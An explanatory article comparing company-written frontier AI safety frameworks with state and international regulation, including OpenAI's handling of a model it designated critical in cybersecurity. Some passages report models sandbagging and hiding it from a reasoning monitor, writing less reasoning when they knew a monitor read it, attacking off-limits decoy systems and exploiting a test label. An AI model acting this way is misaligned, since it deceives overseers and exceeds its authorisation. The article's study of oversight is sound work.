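# Company-written AI safety frameworks and regulation: what regulators ask for and how developers compare

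## What frontier safety frameworks are and where they came from

A frontier safety framework is a document an AI developer writes to state which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do if they reach specified levels of danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Governments at first only asked for such documents, but some now require them by law.

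Frontier AI models are those among the most capable of their time. Laws usually define them by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate before it knows what the model can do. The companies that signed a joint pledge in Seoul in 2024 defined them by ability instead. The pledge, archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. That definition stays current as models improve, but it leaves a good deal to the judgement of the company applying it.

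The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by the models themselves. The fears include a model helping people build biological weapons they could not otherwise build, or automating attacks on critical infrastructure. Many developers also test for automated AI research, in which a model does the work of expert researchers and so speeds up the development of its successors. Some add loss of control, such as a model copying itself across servers and earning money to keep running, or deceiving the developers who monitor it. METR notes that the framework of Cohere, which sells to businesses, puts less weight on catastrophe than most. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

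### The basic commitment

A framework is built around a conditional promise: if a model turns out to be able to do X, the developer will do Y or, if it cannot, hold back. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which popularised the idea, uses biological weapons as an example. If tests show that a language model can guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols that now demand real expertise, the developer must stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help, through refusal training, monitoring or limits on use. It must also protect the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove the restrictions.

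If a developer cannot prevent misuse of a model, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. Developers call the level of ability that triggers these duties a "capability threshold" and call the protections against misuse and theft "safeguards".

Safety frameworks depend on tests for catastrophic risks. METR acknowledged in 2023 that the science of such testing was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues still found no clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking a model's abilities to it. A framework can therefore set out precise procedures and still rely on judgement about the danger it guards against.

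### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, before AI companies had safety frameworks, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven American companies. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records eight more joining that September. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights as they would their most valuable trade secrets, and to publish reports on their safety tests. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then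 on the market, which excluded existing products such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

None of the eight commitments specified what a company had to do if a test went badly. A developer could run every test, publish an alarming result and still release the model without technically breaking any commitment. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without naming anyone to audit the companies or hold them accountable.

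Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023 addressed the first of these gaps. Anthropic (2023) announced that it would sort models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its own models of the time at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but the information they gave was either too unreliable to be useful or available through a search engine. Level 3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert red-teamers could show any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, and it contrasted this with a promise only to carry out red-teaming. It also accepted that it would have to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. It had not yet defined level 4, but promised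 to write the measures for that level before it reached level 3.

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general proposal a week later, although Anthropic credited the group with originating the idea. The proposal asked for five things in a good policy:

- limits, meaning the test results that would make further scaling unsafe
- the protections needed to contain the risk
- procedures for evaluation
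- a response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the developer keeps to the policy

METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found danger. Some readers feared that governments would treat such policies as a reason not to regulate. In October 2023, METR revised the page to say that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, then or later. It presented them as practice for regulation, a way to learn which tests and protections work before they become compulsory.

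The UK Government was already asking for something similar before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It requested several leading companies' policies in nine areas, the first of which it called "responsible capability scaling". Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had replied by 27 October, according to LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023). These replies did not necessarily include a framework with thresholds. Anthropic already had one, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

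OpenAI's first version built on the same idea, but it graded the risk that remained after safety measures, whereas Anthropic graded the measures to match the model. OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's autonomy. Under the rules quoted in METR's March 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

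Three companies already had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, where the practice became an international commitment. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation was enough.

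Companies, not governments, were to set the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They could revise their approach later if they publicly explained why, and could withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of disclosing it outweighed the benefit to society. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

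Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. In early 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, listed eleven signatories with a framework and seven without one, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing governance practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. NVIDIA then published a framework, and METR put the total at twelve in March 2025. The December edition lists the same twelve, so ten months after the deadline eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing that METR counted. Publishing was the easier part of the pledge, and The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the original sixteen companies had failed to meet every component of it.

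### Policy, pledge, code and law

People call all of these texts "commitments", which hides who can change them and what happens to a company that breaks one.

A company's own policy binds it only as far as the company chooses. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British request, describes the company as "unilaterally adopting" its policy. Its board can amend the policy without outside approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance structure. Such a policy can still acquire some legal weight. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, the commentator Wildeford points out that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do. A safety measure that most developers adopt may therefore become part of what a court considers reasonable care.

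When a company makes a pledge to a government, such as the White House or Seoul commitments, it makes its promises to an outside party, sometimes with a deadline. There is no penalty for breaking the pledge, but a company that misses the deadline risks harming its reputation and perhaps making legislators less friendly to it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more closely tied to the law. Signing is optional, but developers must comply with the AI Act and can use the Code to show that they do. Those that decline to sign must show compliance another way.

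California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer still decides how to define its thresholds, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework.

The same document can fill more than one of these roles. Anthropic wrote its policy on its own initiative and later used it to meet its Seoul pledge. A developer may also publish a separate framework to comply with a statute, so that its voluntary policy can be stricter or change faster. A report that a company has "weakened its safety commitments" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which document the company changed.

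### Letting firms write the rules

Regulators outside AI have relied on company-written rules for decades. In a 1982 article, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm would write rules fitted to its own circumstances. A public agency would approve the rules or send them back as too weak, after citizens' groups had a chance to comment. The firm would pay for its own inspectors, overseen by the agency, and breaking the approved rules would be an offence. Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each business better and adapt faster than general ones, but he acknowledged that some firms would write theirs to evade the spirit of the law.

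In 2003, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a broader family of approaches, which they called management-based regulation. They divided a firm's activity into planning, acting and producing an output, and observed that the state can intervene at any stage. It can prescribe a technology, such as a particular chimney filter, or limit an output, such as smoke. It can also require the firm to identify its hazards, write down how it will control them and follow that plan. Food safety rules often take this last form. Coglianese and Lazer argued that it suits industries where firms differ widely and the regulator cannot easily measure the result it cares about. State approval is central to Braithwaite's scheme but optional in theirs.

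A uniform rule works differently from both. For AI, it might require a specific safeguard before any developer releases a model that scores above a set threshold on a specific test. Every company would face the same requirement, so rivals would be easy to compare and no company would gain an advantage by writing lenient rules for itself. But someone has to know where to set the threshold, and a mistake would affect every company at once.

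The case for company-written AI rules looks strong on one of Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions, because catastrophes are rare and the tests that stand in for them are immature, so a regulator can hardly measure the output. It looks weaker on the other, because the frontier developers are few and build broadly similar products, which makes a common standard more practical than it would be for thousands of food factories. The small number also makes Braithwaite's approval step easier, at least in paperwork, since an agency would have only a dozen or two documents to read. It would still need staff who can tell a sound threshold from an empty one. California legally requires developers to write and follow a framework, but the state doesn't have to approve it first.

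Wildeford considers it normal for company policies to become joint pledges and then law. He cites aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices later became the basis of federal rules, but concedes that this took decades and that AI may not have that long. Whether the same path suits AI depends on whether regulators want company-written rules permanently or only until they know enough to write their own. It also depends on what rival developers promise and do, since a framework that one company follows and the others ignore may do little to change the overall danger.

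A developer that moves first may have to pay for tests and security and accept delays, all of which its competitors avoid. If lawmakers later copy its practices, competitors can also accuse it of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit a regulated firm. In 2023, METR addressed the competitive disadvantage by suggesting an escape clause. A developer might in some scenarios continue scaling beyond its own limits if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

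## How a framework turns a test result into a decision

A developer applying its framework chooses which risks to cover, sets capability thresholds, tests the model and compares the results with the thresholds. It then applies safeguards, checks that they work, decides whether to go ahead and publishes an account of what it did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, describes each step in detail. In 2026 OpenAI used it to place a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the framework's highest level of danger for the first time.

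### Choosing the risks and setting the thresholds

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. There must be a plausible path from the model to that harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

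Requiring that an ability be measurable can keep a grave danger off the list because nobody has a good test for it. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate research list, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. OpenAI commits to further study of the dangers on that list and sometimes to extra precautions, but it sets no capability thresholds for them. It removed persuasion, one of the four original categories, from the framework altogether and now handles it through its usage rules.

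Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic technical background) create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

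In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them, known as zero-day exploits, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Much depends on how OpenAI interprets "meaningful", "many" and "hardened", which it decides case by case. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentator on the GreaterWrong site called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. That threshold requires a model to automate attacks, and the commentator worried that models might greatly increase what human hackers can do well before then. The Critical threshold seemed extremely high to the commentator.

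### Testing with the safeguards reduced

When a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have helped. An attacker might persuade it to comply, or steal the weights and train it to stop refusing. To approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model, OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks).

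How a developer scores refusals can decide a test's result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning mark. But Astra had refused many of the questions. Counting those refusals as correct answers raised the score to 90%, and OpenAI used this higher figure.

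OpenAI also decides how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities during testing. Its framework sets no minimum number of attempts or hours, and too little effort produces a low score that looks reassuring. OpenAI acknowledges this problem by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. It had caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it is inclined to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably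 catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

### Why a clean test may settle little

Even an honest model and a diligent tester can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 20 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

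A model that succeeds on about one attempt in seven would therefore still pass such a test one time in twenty. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 failures in a row, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. These differences matter because attackers can repeat their attempts. With a success rate of 5%, someone who tries 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

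The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Real attempts often share a prompt, a set of tools and a time limit, so they may all fail for the same reason. If the model lacked a piece of software it needed, 20 failures could be little more informative than one. The bound also applies only to the task as tested, and a better scaffold might give a very different success rate.

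The same caution applies to tests of how a model behaves. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks alongside decoy systems that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in a note added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

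A positive result is much easier to interpret than a negative one, because a single working exploit proves that the model can write exploits. Developers can therefore show that a model is dangerous with far fewer tests than they need to show that it is safe.

### Comparing the result with the threshold

For its automated tests, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The scores do not bind the group, and under the framework its finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

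For example, Astra exceeded the warning mark on three of the four biology tests for High, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution but acknowledged that later laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Astra stayed below the mark on all four tests for Critical, which measured biological design and included three new tests.

Those marks are tentative. OpenAI wrote that setting a mark was difficult for each new test, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the mark at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. Predicting the behaviour of one harmless protein is also quite different from designing a pathogen, so the company has to judge how much the test matters as well as where to set the mark.

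OpenAI retired two older design tests at the same time. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions worked out that only one would, because a label in the test environment contained "single_true".

### Safeguards, sign-off and publication

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI plans for both malicious users and a misaligned model that causes harm on its own. It can counter malicious users with refusal training, monitoring or restricted access. It can guard against misalignment through better training, oversight of the model's actions, or limits on what the model can reach. The framework offers these measures as examples rather than a checklist. Models that reach the High threshold need safeguards before deployment. Models that reach the Critical threshold also need them during development,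 even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them.

OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI puts no number on this, and the GreaterWrong commentator found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Anthropic's original red-teaming condition for level 3 models was easier to check. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

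OpenAI promises outside testing of models and safeguards only where it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. It has since gone further, agreeing in November 2026 to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's work includes assessing alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

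OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Company leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. It can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company has to approve them.

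For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying. It can redact or summarise this information to protect safety or its intellectual property. Readers can usually examine the company's reasoning only after it has decided to deploy.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Astra case began shortly afterward. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the break-in.

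On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

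The framework seems to require more than this. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards the model needs. The 2025 text does not provide those standards, and its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level.

OpenAI slowed development without stopping it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run. Many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems, but some Astra training already met the new requirements and could continue. OpenAI said the measures greatly burdened its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the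 computation needed to run the monitored models.

The Astra evaluations were only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's August post cited both the break-in and the evidence about Astra, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. The evaluations' clearest effect was the selective pause on work that fell short of the new security requirements.

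Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. Until 1 September the company had found only that Astra might be Critical, so the duty to halt had arguably not begun. The framework also does not require OpenAI to publish the missing standards or add them to the document, so the company could treat the security requirements it drew up in August as sufficient. A stricter reader would expect a written standard for Critical models before large-scale training resumed. OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. It had done real work on security by then, but only OpenAI judged whether that work was enough.

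The evidence for the designation was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

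In expert-led tests, Astra also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On a hardened operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's announcement described these two. A company could have used the word "many" to justify keeping its model below Critical, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

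In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this first layer, leaving usage monitoring and account restrictions to deal with those.

The monitoring also has a weakness, because OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions, it wrote down less of its reasoning and the monitor missed more of its attacks on a decoy. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every attack. The UK AI Security Institute, which had limited time with Astra, found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring but did not test whether the model would succeed.

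OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards for everyone else could interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security.

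OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it does not appear to have done so. OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance framework in May, but described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In August it promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's most recent publication on the subject, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers its controls from research to public release, but the 2025 edition of the framework still seems to be the latest.

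### Why uncertainty leaves the decision with the company

OpenAI's case for relying on judgement is largely technical. Tests become less useful as models improve, and the company had to replace the ones it used to identify High cybersecurity abilities because its models had become too capable for them. A rule written around those tests in 2025 would have been little use for Astra, and one based on ExploitBench alone would have relied on scores that reflect memory as well as skill.

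OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation to become a "safety case", the structured argument from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. But it does not yet expect the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

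This is a good argument against fixed scores, but it doesn't settle who should make the judgement. An outside body with access to the model could weigh the same incomplete evidence. A developer could also commit in advance to a standard of proof, despite the uncertainty. It could state the highest success rate it will tolerate on a dangerous task and how many independent attempts it will make, then replace the task whenever it stops being a useful test.

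A developer could also promise to treat every unclear result as dangerous. OpenAI voluntarily did roughly this on 7 August. Its framework calls for extra safeguards once a model is "forecasted to reach" Critical, but the company decides when a forecast is firm enough. It makes that decision under pressure to keep advancing the technology. At a briefing on 18 August, covered in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakob Pachocki described "an incredible feeling of urgency" to do so and to prepare for similar progress outside OpenAI.

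## How American states hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer breaks its own rules, the state's attorney general can sue. California's law took effect in January 2026 and New York's follows in January 2027. Illinois will require frameworks and annual outside audits from January 2028.

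All three laws require less than some legislators first proposed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American and international approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. The comparison covers events up to June 2026.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024. Before training a large model, developers would have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the bill's text as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. They would also have had to submit their safety plans to the attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon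 Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill also provided for external audits and, according to CSIS, placed duties on the auditors and on companies supplying computing power.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would have applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, as The Decoder reported in *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*.

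Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It still selects models by the computation used to train them and adds a test based on the developer's revenue, so it doesn't resolve Newsom's objection about size. The main change was in what covered companies must do. SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, which CSIS found in none of the newer bills it examined from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan.

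Between the two bills, in June 2025, a working group of experts published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned after the veto. The group argued for transparency because developers know far more about their models than the public or the government does. It cited the history of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking from the public. If developers disclose their risks and safeguards, outside researchers can check their claims and legislators can base later rules on evidence. The group also recommended third-party assessments so that governments would not have to take those disclosures on trust.

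A California State Assembly committee said in its analysis that SB 53 sought to implement these recommendations. It called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch". In July 2025 legislators added a requirement for developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. The enacted law requires the kind of disclosure the report argued for, but no independent check on what developers disclose. On third-party evaluation, developers must only describe their approach to using third parties and disclose how far those parties were involved in assessing each new model.

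### What SB 53 requires

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Only "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must write a framework.

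The framework must cover ten topics. It must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests against them, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both the tests and the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, responses to incidents, and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The remaining topics are national and international standards, internal governance, and how the developer updates the framework.

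The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but there is no minimum standard to meet, so a company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in similar form, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

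Besides publishing and following the framework, large developers must review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

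A developer does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

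Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

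Under these definitions, this provision would not require a developer to report a foreign intelligence service's theft of its best model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt. It is also unclear whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts. Without injuries or catastrophic damage, it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Even then, OpenAI could point out that the agents were taking part in an evaluation at the time.

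SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence covers only statements, so a company can still be penalised for failing to follow its framework, even if it sincerely believed it was following it.

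Employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations, or specific and substantial dangers to the public, to the attorney general without retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. These employees may be the most likely source of evidence that a company has departed from its framework, since the public can't see most of the relevant decisions.

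The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations when a single failure lasts for months. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this provision.

### What New York and Illinois changed

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois copied much of it, including the ten topics, the definition of catastrophic risk, and the thresholds for computation and revenue.

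New York began with a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model if they determined that it created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An early version also required outside evaluations, but legislators dropped that requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition.

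Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The text she signed still allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, although her press release said $1 million and $3 million. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It repealed the earlier text and replaced it with one much closer to California's law, with the lower penalties. It also dropped the ban on release, which would have applied only if the developer itself found its model too dangerous.

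The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than California's law in a few places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more. Developers need the office's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners, and pay a share of the office's costs.

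Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

Summaries of the Illinois law disagree about its dates and penalties. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, while the framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. The section on incident reports sets no later date, so it appears to start when the act takes effect, which LegiScan lists as January 2027. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that legislators had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, but this is true of only some duties.

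| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
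| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

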